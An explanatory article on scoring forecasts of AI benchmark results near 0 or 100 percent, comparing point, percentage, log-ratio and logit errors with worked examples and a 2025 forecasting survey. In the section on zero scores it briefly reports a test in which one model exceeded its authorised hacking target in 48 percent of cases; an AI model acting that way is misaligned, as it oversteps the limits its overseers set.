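# Measuring Forecast Error for Benchmark Scores Near 0 or 100 Percent

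## Benchmark scores, their limits and how forecasts of them are tested

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models and track progress over time. A model's score is the percentage of tasks it gets right. Forecasters extrapolate from past scores, often to estimate when AI systems will be able to do some kind of work, and they can check a forecast against a new model's score. This check becomes unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. Scores can't go beyond those limits, so a forecast that badly misjudged the pace of progress can still be within a point or two of the actual score.

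Stanford HAI's annual survey of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, describes two typical benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, each with ten options. In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives the code of a real program and a report of a bug, and must fix the bug. The score on both benchmarks is the fraction of tasks the model gets right.

The same Stanford report also charts performance relative to a human baseline, so a model can score 105 percent. On that chart, SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent in 2025, but the highest share of faults repaired that the report lists, as of February 2026, is 76.8 percent. Scoring a forecast of one quantity against the other would produce an error of about twenty points even if the forecast were accurate.

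### Why scores over time tend to trace an S

A model can solve anywhere from none to all of a benchmark's tasks, so its score must be between 0 and 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, points out that scores only distinguish models between these limits, since a bad model and a much worse one can both score 0 percent, and a good model and a much better one can both score 100 percent. Progress near either limit therefore barely changes the score.

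Scores rise fastest in the middle of the range because of how difficulty is spread across the tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a benchmark as a sample of items ranked by difficulty, and argues that the items that best distinguish models are mostly those at the edge of what the best current models can do. As models improve, that edge moves to harder items. If most items are of medium difficulty, the score rises slowly while models master the few easy ones, quickly as they master the medium ones, and slowly again when only a few hard ones remain.

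Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put this into a formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is the logistic sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and levels off at both ends. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50 percent. Ho and colleagues chose the sigmoid for its simplicity. They assumed that scores rise roughly linearly with capability until the benchmark becomes too easy, and used the sigmoid to make the change in slope gradual.

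The formula relates scores to capability, but forecasters usually want to relate scores to time. If capability grows by about the same amount each year, a plot of scores against time has the same shape as a plot of scores against capability. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models did rise roughly linearly. Suppose that the quantity inside the brackets, α(C − D), starts at −4 and grows by 2 every year. The score then rises from 1.8 percent to 11.9, 50, 88.1 and 98.2 percent. Although capability grows by the same amount each year, the yearly score gains are about 10, 38, 38 and 10 points, followed by only about 1.5 points in the fifth year.

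Actual scores follow this pattern loosely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits three shapes to the best score reached by each date on five benchmarks: a logistic sigmoid, a Gompertz curve (an S whose two halves differ) and a straight line. It compares them using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower values are better. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the logistic curve was clearly best, with a value of 16.7 against 29.6 for the line. It was also best on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, but only by about one unit, a negligible difference. The straight line was best on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On HumanEval, a programming test, the best fit was a Gompertz curve that levelled off at an impossible 104 percent.

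Each of these series had only seven to ten points, which is few for fitting a curve with four parameters. The fitted ceiling for GPQA Diamond, 92 percent, is also slightly below the 93 percent that Stanford HAI gives as the top result for 2025. The S-shape is therefore only a reasonable starting assumption. The straight lines are not absurd either, since a benchmark whose tasks are spread evenly over the range of difficulty would produce one, at least until scores reached the limit.

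### Odds and the logit

A standard way to undo the flattening is to convert scores to logits. The odds of success are the share of successes divided by the share of failures, p/(1 − p), where p is the score written as a fraction. A model that solves 75 percent of the tasks has odds of 3, or three successes for every failure. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). It reverses the logistic sigmoid, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

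| Score | Failures per 100 tasks | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 75% | 25 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 98% | 2 | 49 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |

Logits are symmetric around 50 percent except for their sign, so 99 percent has a logit of 4.60 and 1 percent has a logit of −4.60. The logit is undefined at exactly 0 or 100 percent because the odds are zero or infinite.

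The last two rows matter most for forecasting. The step from 98 to 99 percent moves the logit by 0.70, almost eighteen times as much as the 0.04 for the step from 50 to 51 percent. Under the formula above, the logit of the score is α(C − D), so the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line. In the invented series that began at 1.8 percent, the logit rises by exactly 2 each year, including the year when the score barely moves.

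### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close together to separate the models reliably and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. This is stricter than common usage in the field, where a benchmark is often called saturated when scores on it are very high. The paper defines the ceiling as the highest score that any model has achieved, which may be well below 100 percent. Faulty questions can lower the ceiling, and lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can keep the lowest scores above 0.

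This definition does not depend on human performance. The expert baseline on GPQA Diamond is 81.2 percent. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o3 model passed it in late 2024 with 87.7 percent, and the best score still rose by about five points in the following year. Tightly clustered scores are also not quite enough to show saturation. In early 2026 the top fifteen models on MMLU-Pro all scored between 87 and 91.2 percent. With 12,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 90 percent is only about 0.3 points, so the gap of four points between the first model and the fifteenth is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions.

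Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when the top models' scores cluster with no apparent ceiling. The cause may be the models, noisy measurement or the benchmark itself, and a new kind of model can end the stagnation. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract pattern puzzles, as an example. A forecaster can therefore expect little further improvement on a saturated benchmark but a possible jump on a stagnated one.

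Saturated benchmarks are difficult to distinguish from stagnated ones in practice, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks, but their index measures how tightly the leading scores cluster and uses the best score as the ceiling. Scores clustered at 40 percent can therefore produce as high an index value as scores clustered at 95 percent. Some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnated, so the count is better read as the number that had stopped separating the leading models.

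Saturation can also leave a forecast with no outcome to compare it with, because evaluators drop or rebuild benchmarks that no longer distinguish between models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of an independent testing company, now lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the mathematics test AIME 2025 as legacy evaluations. In October 2026, the company also removed saturated questions from its own knowledge benchmark, AA-Omniscience, and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores on the revised set measure performance on different tasks, so they are not a fair test of forecasts made for the old set.

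### Testing a forecasting method on the past

A backtest evaluates a forecasting method on past data, which is quicker than waiting for new results. The analyst fits the method only to data up to some past date, called the forecast origin, and compares the resulting forecast with what came next. The time from the forecast origin to the outcome is the horizon.

A single origin proves little, because one odd result can make a poor method look good. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, recommends moving the origin forward and forecasting again from each new position. Take an invented benchmark for which the best score appears every December. The analyst fits a curve to the scores up to December 2022 and forecasts December 2023, a horizon of one year. Then the 2023 score joins the data, the analyst refits the curve and forecasts December 2024, and the same procedure yields a forecast for December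 2025. Three origins give three errors, all at the same horizon. Two methods, A and B, might do as follows:

| Forecast for | Actual score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 70% | 64% | 69% |
| December 2024 | 90% | 88% | 88% |
| December 2025 | 99% | 98.8% | 96% |

The point error is the forecast minus the actual score, in percentage points. Method B had the smaller average error, ignoring signs, at 2.0 points against 2.7 for method A, but method A was more accurate relative to the actual number of failures. Method A expected 36 failures per 100 tasks where there were 30, then 12 where there were 10, then 1.2 where there was 1, overstating failures by a fifth each time. Method B was almost exact in the first year, but in the last year it expected four times as many failures as occurred.

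The same data can favour different methods under different error measures, so the analyst has to choose the measure before comparing methods. Otherwise, they could pick whichever measure favours the method they already preferred. The choice should depend on what the forecast is for. A reader who wants to know where a leaderboard will stand may care about the error in points, while one who wants to know how often a system will still fail cares about the failure rate.

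Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then tested each method on every group after the first, fitting it to all the earlier groups each time. They measured accuracy by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual scores. The best method used a model's release date to predict a summary of its results across several benchmarks, then used that summary to predict its score on an individual benchmark. This method's error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to release dates.

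Pimpale and colleagues warn that these errors are based on few data points, because they scored the complete methods only on models that were the best of their time. Root mean square error also gives large misses most of the weight, because it squares each error. Large misses happen mainly in the steep middle of the S-curve, where a small error in timing shifts the predicted score by many points, compared with hardly any near the ceiling. A method's rank therefore depends largely on how well it predicted scores in the middle of the curve.

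Suppose a forecaster predicts that a model will score 98 percent on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, and it scores 99. The error is one percentage point, which would place this forecast among the best in most backtests. But the forecaster expected 20 failures, twice as many as the 10 that occurred.

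## Why percentage errors and log ratios mislead near the limits

A forecast of 98 percent for a model that scores 99 percent can count as excellent or poor, depending on the error measure. The table lists four measures that analysts commonly use, where f is the forecast and a is the actual score. The last two columns apply each measure to a one-point miss, first near 0 and then near 100.

| Measure | Formula | Forecast 2, actual 1 | Forecast 98, actual 99 |
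|---|---|---|---|
| Point error | f − a | +1 point | −1 point |
| Percentage error | size of f − a, divided by a | 100% | 1.0% |
| Symmetric percentage error | size of f − a, divided by the average of f and a | 67% | 1.0% |
| Log ratio | ln(f/a) | +0.69 | −0.01 |

Percentage error makes the low forecast look about a hundred times worse than the high one, because it divides the low forecast's miss by 1 and the high forecast's miss by 99. Near the ceiling the divisor is always close to 100, so a miss of one point becomes an error of about 1 percent, or 0.01 as a log ratio. The three relative measures therefore add almost no information there beyond the point error.

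Symmetric percentage error was meant to fix problems with ordinary percentage error. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (2017), it replaced percentage error in the M3-Competition, a large contest between forecasting methods, and its values always lie between 0 and 200 percent. But according to the same paper, it is significantly biased towards large forecasts. If the actual value is 10, for example, a forecast of 5 has an error of 67 percent, while a forecast of 15 has an error of only 40 percent.

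### Counting failures instead of successes

A forecast of 98 percent for a score of 99 percent has a percentage error of 1 percent and a log ratio of −0.01. If we express the same forecast and score as failure rates, they become 2 percent and 1 percent, so the percentage error is 100 percent and the log ratio is 0.69.

This suggests that the size of the error on a capped score should not depend on whether the analyst counts successes or failures. The sign may flip, since predicting too many successes means predicting too few failures. Point error meets this requirement, because (100 − f) − (100 − a) is just −(f − a), but the other three measures do not.

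Developers report some results as success rates and others as failure rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 page introducing the model, reports a success rate of 96.0 percent on GPQA Diamond and a failure rate of 4.2 percent on an internal hallucination benchmark. A forecast of 6 percent for the hallucination benchmark would have had a percentage error of 43 percent. If OpenAI had published the share of answers without hallucinations, the same forecast would have been 94 percent against a result of 95.8 percent, a percentage error of 1.9 percent.

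The label can also decide which forecasting method wins. The invented backtest in the previous section compared methods A and B on actual scores of 70, 90 and 99 percent. These are their average errors, ignoring signs:

| Measure | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage error, counting successes | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Percentage error, counting failures | 20% | 108% |
| Log ratio, counting successes | 0.04 | 0.02 |
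| Log ratio, counting failures | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Method B wins on successes and method A on failures, under both measures.

### Unequal penalties under a cap

If the actual score is 90, a forecast can be at most 10 points too high, a percentage error of 11 percent, but it can be up to 90 points too low, an error of 100 percent. Below 50 the imbalance reverses. If the actual score is 10, a forecast that is too high can have an error of up to 900 percent, while the error of one that is too low still can't exceed 100 percent.

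The cap on scores causes this imbalance, so point error has it too. At an actual score of 90, a forecast can be at most 10 points too high but up to 90 points too low, the same ratio as 11 percent to 100 percent. The log ratio adds a further problem, because its limits depend on whether it is calculated from scores or failures. Calculated from scores, it is at most 0.11 when the forecast score is too high and has no limit when it is too low. Calculated from failures, the actual value is 10 and a forecast of a perfect score becomes 0, so the log ratio has no limit when the forecast score is too high and is at most 2.3 when it is too low.

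Percentage error also favours low forecasts. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* (Tofallis, 2015) found that it systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. According to *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021), the forecast that minimises expected percentage error is never above the median outcome. For a capped score, the direction of this bias depends on whether successes or failures are counted. Suppose a model is equally likely to score 80, 90 or 98 percent. If successes are counted, the forecast with the smallest expected percentage error is 90 percent. If failures are counted, the possible outcomes are 20, 10 and 2 percent, and the best forecast is 2 percent, which corresponds to a score of 98 percent.

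### Scores at or near zero

Percentage error and the log ratio both divide by the actual score, so they fail when it is exactly 0. Hyndman and Koehler (2006) point out in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that the error is then infinite if the forecast is above 0 and undefined if the forecast is correct. Symmetric percentage error stays finite for a wrong forecast, but when the actual score is 0, it is 200 percent for any forecast above 0, so a forecast of 0.1 scores the same as a forecast of 50.

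Scores of zero do occur. One test on OpenAI's page measures how often a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A forecast of 1 percent for GPT-6 Astra would have had an infinite percentage error. If the test had instead reported how often a model stayed within its target, the same forecast would have been 99 percent against an actual score of 100 percent, a percentage error of 1 percent.

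Scores slightly above zero produce finite but strange percentage errors. On ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. The best score by a leading model when the benchmark launched was 0.50 percent, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent with the standard test software, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. A forecaster who expected a best score of 1 percent at launch would have missed by half a percentage point, which is a percentage error of 100 percent. A forecaster who expected 5 percent from GPT-6 Astra would have missed by 57.7 points, almost the entire rise, but the percentage error would be only 92 percent, because it can't exceed 100 percent when the forecast is too low. The log ratio does better here, at 0.69 for the first forecast and −2.53 for the second.

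Adding a constant to both numbers before dividing avoids zeros in the ratio, but the result still depends on whether the score counts successes or failures. With 1 added, the log ratio is 0.41 for a forecast of 2 percent when the actual score is 1 percent, but −0.01 when the same forecast and score are written as 98 and 99 percent.

A more common remedy is to report the median error instead of the mean, so that a few enormous values can't dominate. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid half of each model's scores and tested how well various methods could fill them in. A handful of scores near zero inflated the percentage errors, so the paper reports medians for both percentage error and point error.

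The median percentage error is finite as long as most of the errors are, but it ignores the size of the large ones. Errors of 3, 5, 8, 300 and infinity have a median of 8, and so do errors of 3, 5, 8, 9 and 10. If the low scores belong to new, hard benchmarks, the median hides the misses that a forecaster of AI progress may care about most. Taking the median also doesn't fix the relabelling problem, since each percentage error still depends on what the analyst counts.

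Even with medians, Zeng and Papailiopoulos got different rankings when they measured error in percentages rather than points. The ten best methods by percentage error were all regressions, which predict a score from similar benchmarks or models. The three best by point error all used matrix completion, which fills in the whole table from a few underlying factors. However, the differences were tiny, at 7.7 versus 7.8 percent within the top ten and 4.62 versus 4.63 points within the top three. The regressions also left some scores unpredicted, which could have let them avoid difficult ones. The change in ranking is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of measure matters in practice.

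### Where log ratios work

The log ratio suits quantities that have no upper limit and whose errors grow with their size. Tofallis recommends it for data with such errors when they are multiplicative. One example is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. Forecasts of 2 hours against an actual 1 and 20 hours against an actual 10 are both too high by a factor of two, and both have a log ratio of 0.69. A forecast of half the actual value has a log ratio of the same size, −0.69, but its percentage error is 50 percent, compared with 100 percent for a forecast of double the actual value.

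The log ratio also suits a quantity such as hours per task because relabelling the quantity doesn't change the size of the error. An analyst can convert hours per task to tasks per hour by taking the reciprocal, which only flips the sign of the log ratio. But switching a capped score from successes to failures means subtracting it from 100, which generally changes the size of the log ratio as well.

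Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the natural logarithm of METR's time horizon, which puts progress on a roughly straight line. For mathematics benchmarks, it instead fits a logistic model that estimates each AI model's ability from its answers, accounting for the difficulty of the questions.

### The dispute over exponential curves

An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a rising exponential is fitted to a score that cannot exceed 100 percent, the curve must eventually pass that limit. This was at issue in a public dispute in March 2026. In *The Shape of the Thing*, Ethan Mollick argued that AI was improving exponentially and plotted scores on four benchmarks, each with an exponential curve. One was GPQA Diamond, where the best score was 94 percent. Another was GDPval, in which industry experts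 compare a model's work with that of experienced professionals. The GDPval score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so it also cannot exceed 100 percent.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a reply published the same month, argued that the charts were evidence against exponential improvement. The exponential for GPQA Diamond had reached 100 percent at the end of 2025, and the chart drew it flat from there. It also lay above the scores of the eight latest models, and a run of misses on one side usually means that the curve has the wrong shape. The curve for GDPval fitted its five data points closely, but it doubled every 237 days and was due to pass 100 percent around 21 April. On a third chart, for a collection of pencil puzzles, the fit appeared to leave out the oldest model, perhaps because its score was exactly zero, which a logarithmic fit can't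 include. The critic concluded that all four benchmarks showed S-shaped, slowing improvement.

The critic judged the curves mostly by eye, but Krakauer's comparison of fitted curves, described in the previous section, gives some support to the argument about GPQA Diamond. A logistic curve fitted the best scores on that benchmark much better than a straight line did, though the comparison did not include an exponential.

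Mollick had partly anticipated the objection, writing in the post that the benchmarks show few signs of a slowdown, "at least until they reach the top possible score on the test", and in another post that the improvement was "technically" logistic. On this reading, the exponential describes only the early phase, when a logistic curve is almost exponential, but that phase is short. An exponential that matches the start of a logistic curve is at 11 percent when the logistic reaches 10, at 25 when it reaches 20, and at 100 when it reaches 50. The scores on the GPQA Diamond chart ran from about 12 to 94 percent, so most of that range lies outside the early phase.

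A broader defence is that sceptics tend to predict the end of exponential growth too soon. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, grants that all exponential growth eventually slows but argues that it need not do so at the moment someone analyses it. Its main example is a team that wrongly expected the growth of METR's time horizon to level off. The argument is good for a quantity measured in hours, because nothing fixes the date by which its growth must slow. It is much weaker for a percentage, because a score of 83 percent can't double even once.

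On 23 April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported a GDPval score of 84.9 percent for the new model, up from 83.0 for GPT-5.4. The exponential forecast, starting from 87 percent on 5 March with a doubling time of 237 days, gave about 100.4 percent for that day, 15.5 points too high. A score of 84.9 percent can grow by less than a fifth before it reaches 100, yet later in the year *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, another post on Mollick's blog, still listed GDPval among measures rising "at a better than exponential rate".

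On GPQA Diamond, percentage error would have hidden most of the forecast's failure. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0, but the flattened curve implied a perfect score and had done so for nine months. The percentage error is only 4.2 percent, which makes the forecast look successful. If we measure the share of wrong answers instead, the forecast was 0 percent and the actual value was 4 percent, an error of 100 percent.

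The critic was right about the shape of the curves but went too far in inferring that AI was improving more slowly. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in capability, or the reverse. As the formula in the previous section shows, steady growth in capability is enough to produce an S-shaped score curve. Both sides could agree that if the odds of success grow exponentially, the score follows a logistic curve and never reaches 100 percent.

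### What point error gets right

Of the four measures, only point error passes the relabelling test. It is also defined for every possible pair of scores, including 0 and 100, and anyone who can read a leaderboard understands a miss of three points.

Hyndman and Koehler's own proposal keeps most of these advantages. Their scaled error divides the miss by the average error from the simplest method, repeating the last value, on the earlier data. On a benchmark, that average error is the average size of the change from one score to the next. It is the same for failures as for successes, so the scaled error also stays the same when successes are relabelled as failures. But within one benchmark's history, the scaled error is the point error in different units. If the score rose from 12 to 50 and then to 88 percent, the average change is 38 points, and a later miss of one point has a scaled error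 of only 0.03.

Both measures are weak because a point matters far more near the limits than in the middle of the scale. The best methods in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's test had a median error of about 4.6 points. Around a score of 50, that error changes the expected number of failures by less than a tenth. If the actual score is 95, the same error means predicting either almost twice as many failures as occurred or almost none. The logit error, the difference between the logits of the two scores, separates these cases and still passes the relabelling test.

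## Measuring the miss on the logit scale

The logit error is the logit of the forecast minus the logit of the actual score. If f is the forecast and a is the actual score, both written as fractions, then

logit error = ln(f/(1 − f)) − ln(a/(1 − a))

A positive error means the forecast was too high. A forecast of 98 percent has a logit error of −0.70 if the model scores 99 percent, while a forecast of 50 percent has a logit error of −0.04 if the model scores 51 percent.

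### Why the label doesn't matter

The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom. The logit error is therefore ln f − ln(1 − f) − ln a + ln(1 − a). Grouping the successes together and the failures together gives

logit error = ln(f/a) − ln((1 − f)/(1 − a))

Here ln(f/a) is the log ratio calculated from scores, and ln((1 − f)/(1 − a)) is the log ratio calculated from failure rates. An analyst who counts failures instead of successes replaces f with 1 − f and a with 1 − a, so the two log ratios swap places and the result changes only its sign.

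For the forecast of 98 percent, the log ratio of scores is −0.01 and the log ratio of failure rates is 0.69, so nearly all of the logit error comes from the failures. For a forecast of 2 percent when the actual score is 1 percent, nearly all of it comes from the successes. The logit error is close in size to the log ratio of whichever outcome is rare, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which one that is.

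In the invented backtest from the first section, method A did better when the analyst counted failures, and method B did better when the analyst counted successes. On the logit scale, method A's average error is 0.22 and method B's is 0.56, whichever the analyst counts. Most of method B's total error comes from its forecast of 96 percent for a score of 99, which has an error of −1.42.

### Odds ratios and points

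Raising e to the power of the logit error gives the forecast odds divided by the actual odds. An error of 0.69 means the forecaster expected odds twice as high as the actual ones, and an error of −0.69 means odds half as high. An error of 1 means the forecast odds were too high by a factor of about 2.7, and an error of 0.1 means they were too high by a factor of about 1.1.

To convert a small logit error to points, multiply it by the slope of the logistic sigmoid. The slope at a score of p is p(1 − p), so

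point error ≈ 100 × p(1 − p) × logit error

| Actual score | Slope p(1 − p) | Points per 0.1 logits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The approximation is poor for large errors because the slope changes along the curve. At an actual score of 90 percent, it converts a logit error of +1 into 9 points. The exact calculation multiplies the actual odds of 9 by 2.72, giving odds of 24.5 and a forecast of 96.1 percent, which is 6.1 points too high. An error of −1 corresponds to a forecast of 76.8 percent, which is 13.2 points too low.

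This asymmetry can change which of two forecasts is closer. Suppose one forecaster said 90 percent, another said 99, and the actual score is 95. The forecast of 99 is closer in points, missing by 4 rather than 5. But its logit error is 1.65, compared with −0.75 for the forecast of 90, because it implied one failure per 100 tasks when there were five. If both forecasts are too high or both are too low, the same one is closer on either scale.

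### Errors in the rate of progress

If scores follow a logistic curve, the logit error also measures how wrong the forecaster was about the pace of progress. Suppose that the logit is L at the forecast origin and rises by r each year. After h years it is L + rh. A forecaster who knows L but expects a yearly rise of g will forecast L + gh. Subtracting one from the other gives

logit error = (g − r) × h

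The error equals the horizon times the error in the yearly rate. In the following invented example, the score starts at 50 percent and its logit rises by 1 each year, but the forecaster expects the logit to rise by 1.25.

| Years ahead | Actual score | Forecast | Point error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 77.7% | +4.6 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | +4.3 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.7% | +2.4 | +0.75 |
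| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | +1.1 | +1.00 |

The point error shrinks even though the forecaster misjudges growth by the same amount every year. Dividing the logit error by the horizon gives that amount, 0.25 per year.

Dividing the logit error by the actual yearly rise in the logit gives the miss in years. After two years the error is 0.50 and the logit rises by 1 per year, so the forecast is half a year ahead of the actual trend. If the forecaster also had the wrong starting score, the total error is (g − r)h plus the error in the starting logit.

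These conversions fail when the trend isn't logistic. Suppose a score rises in a straight line from 50 percent by 10 points a year, as scores on some mathematics benchmarks roughly did, and a forecaster expects 9 points a year. The logit error is −0.04 after one year and −0.38 after four, about nine times as large, whereas a logistic trend would make it four times as large. Jumps in the score cause the same problem. So does a ceiling below 100 percent, because the logit levels off even if capability keeps growing. The logit error still compares the forecast odds with the actual odds, but dividing it by the horizon no longer gives a meaningful rate.

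### The 2025 AI Digest survey

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, asked people to forecast the best scores that AI systems would reach by 31 December 2025, about a year ahead. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which had 421 respondents after filtering. The group forecast is the median of the respondents' own median predictions, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

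Four of the benchmarks report a percentage of tasks solved. SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks. OSWorld consists of simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. The forecasts and outcomes below come from Epoch AI's analysis of the survey.

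| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual score | Point error | Percentage error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 | 8.8% | +0.55 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 | 17.4% | −0.57 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | −20.0 | 24.4% | −1.03 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 | 1.7% | −0.03 |

All three measures rank the benchmarks in the same order, but the size of the gaps between them differs. The OSWorld miss is almost twice as large as the SWE-bench miss in points, but the two are nearly equal in logits, because a one-point change affects the odds more at 80 or 90 percent than at 60 or 70. The forecast odds for SWE-bench were 1.7 times the actual odds, and the actual odds for OSWorld were 1.8 times the forecast odds.

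The survey also gave respondents a starting score for each benchmark, which makes it possible to compare the growth they expected with the growth that occurred. On FrontierMath, the starting score jumped from 2 to 24 percent during the survey, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The other three are:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Expected rise in logit | Actual rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 1.79 | 1.24 |
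| OSWorld | 24.5% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench | 35% | 1.11 | 2.14 |

The SWE-bench and OSWorld misses differ when measured in time. At the actual rates of growth, the SWE-bench forecast was about five months too early and the OSWorld forecast was about three months too late. The OSWorld miss was shorter because scores on that benchmark were rising faster. The Cybench forecast was almost six months too late.

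These figures depend on the starting scores, which were partly out of date. The best SWE-bench result rose from 55 to 62 percent in December 2024, while the survey was open. Measured from 62 percent, the actual rise in the logit was only 0.95, and the forecast was about seven months too early. The logit error stays at 0.55 because it depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

For Cybench, the outdated starting score may explain part of the miss. The survey materials gave 35 percent as the record, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government evaluation had already found a score of 45 percent for OpenAI's o1 model. The difference is 0.42 logits, about two-fifths of the total error. If respondents had added the same expected rise of 1.11 logits to the correct starting score, they would have forecast 71 percent. But Epoch AI found that some of them didn't extrapolate from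 past scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking benchmark.

The near-perfect overall median forecast for FrontierMath is less impressive than it looks, because it fell between two groups that missed in opposite directions. The median forecast before the announcement of o3 was below 24 percent, a logit error of −0.78 or lower, and the median afterwards was too high. The starting score of 24 percent also came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas Epoch AI determined the final score. The best score Epoch AI measured for o3 was 18.7 percent.

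The OSWorld outcome is uncertain too. Epoch AI first reported 66.3 percent and later changed it to 72.6. With the earlier figure, the error would have been −6.3 points and −0.27 logits, about half the size in either unit. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters and evaluators were partly looking at different tests. The apparent match between the OSWorld and SWE-bench errors illustrates well how the scales differ, but it's weak evidence that respondents were equally wrong about the two benchmarks.

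Other forecasters also overestimated SWE-bench scores. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The error was 10.5 points, or 0.66 logits. In logits, this is slightly larger than the survey's error, although the forecasters were predicting only a few months ahead rather than a year.

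A fifth benchmark in the survey, RE-Bench, doesn't fit the table because its score isn't a percentage. The benchmark consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. On each problem, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's reference solution scores 1, but an AI system can score above 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the outcome was 1.13. Neither number has a logit, because calculating it would require taking the logarithm of a negative number.

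For RE-Bench, the simple difference of 0.03 is a better measure of the miss than a difference in logits, though the outcome covers only five of the seven problems. Dividing the scores by the maximum would put them on a scale from 0 to 1, but nobody knows the maximum. Epoch AI puts it at about 1.82, and Binksmith and colleagues put it at about 2.0. Even with an agreed maximum, the result wouldn't be a share of tasks solved, so its odds would have no clear meaning.

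The survey's largest logit error came from a question about public opinion. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the actual figure was about 0.625 percent. The forecast was only 1.4 percentage points too high, but its logit error was +1.18. When both percentages are this close to zero, the logit error nearly equals the log of the ratio of forecast to actual, which is 1.16 here.

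### Forecasts given as distributions

Many of the survey's respondents expressed their uncertainty by also giving an 80 percent interval, a range they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome. For SWE-bench Verified, 87 percent of the valid intervals contained the actual score, and for Cybench 70 percent did. These figures are the same on the logit scale, because converting the outcome and the ends of an interval to logits never changes whether the outcome lies inside. They are weak evidence about the respondents' calibration, because all the intervals for one benchmark share a single outcome.

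The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, evaluates a whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome of x or less, and let y be the actual outcome. A perfect forecast would have F jump from 0 to 1 exactly at y. The CRPS squares the gap between F and this perfect step at every x and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 when x is at least y, and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. An equivalent formula is easier to calculate by hand: the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error.

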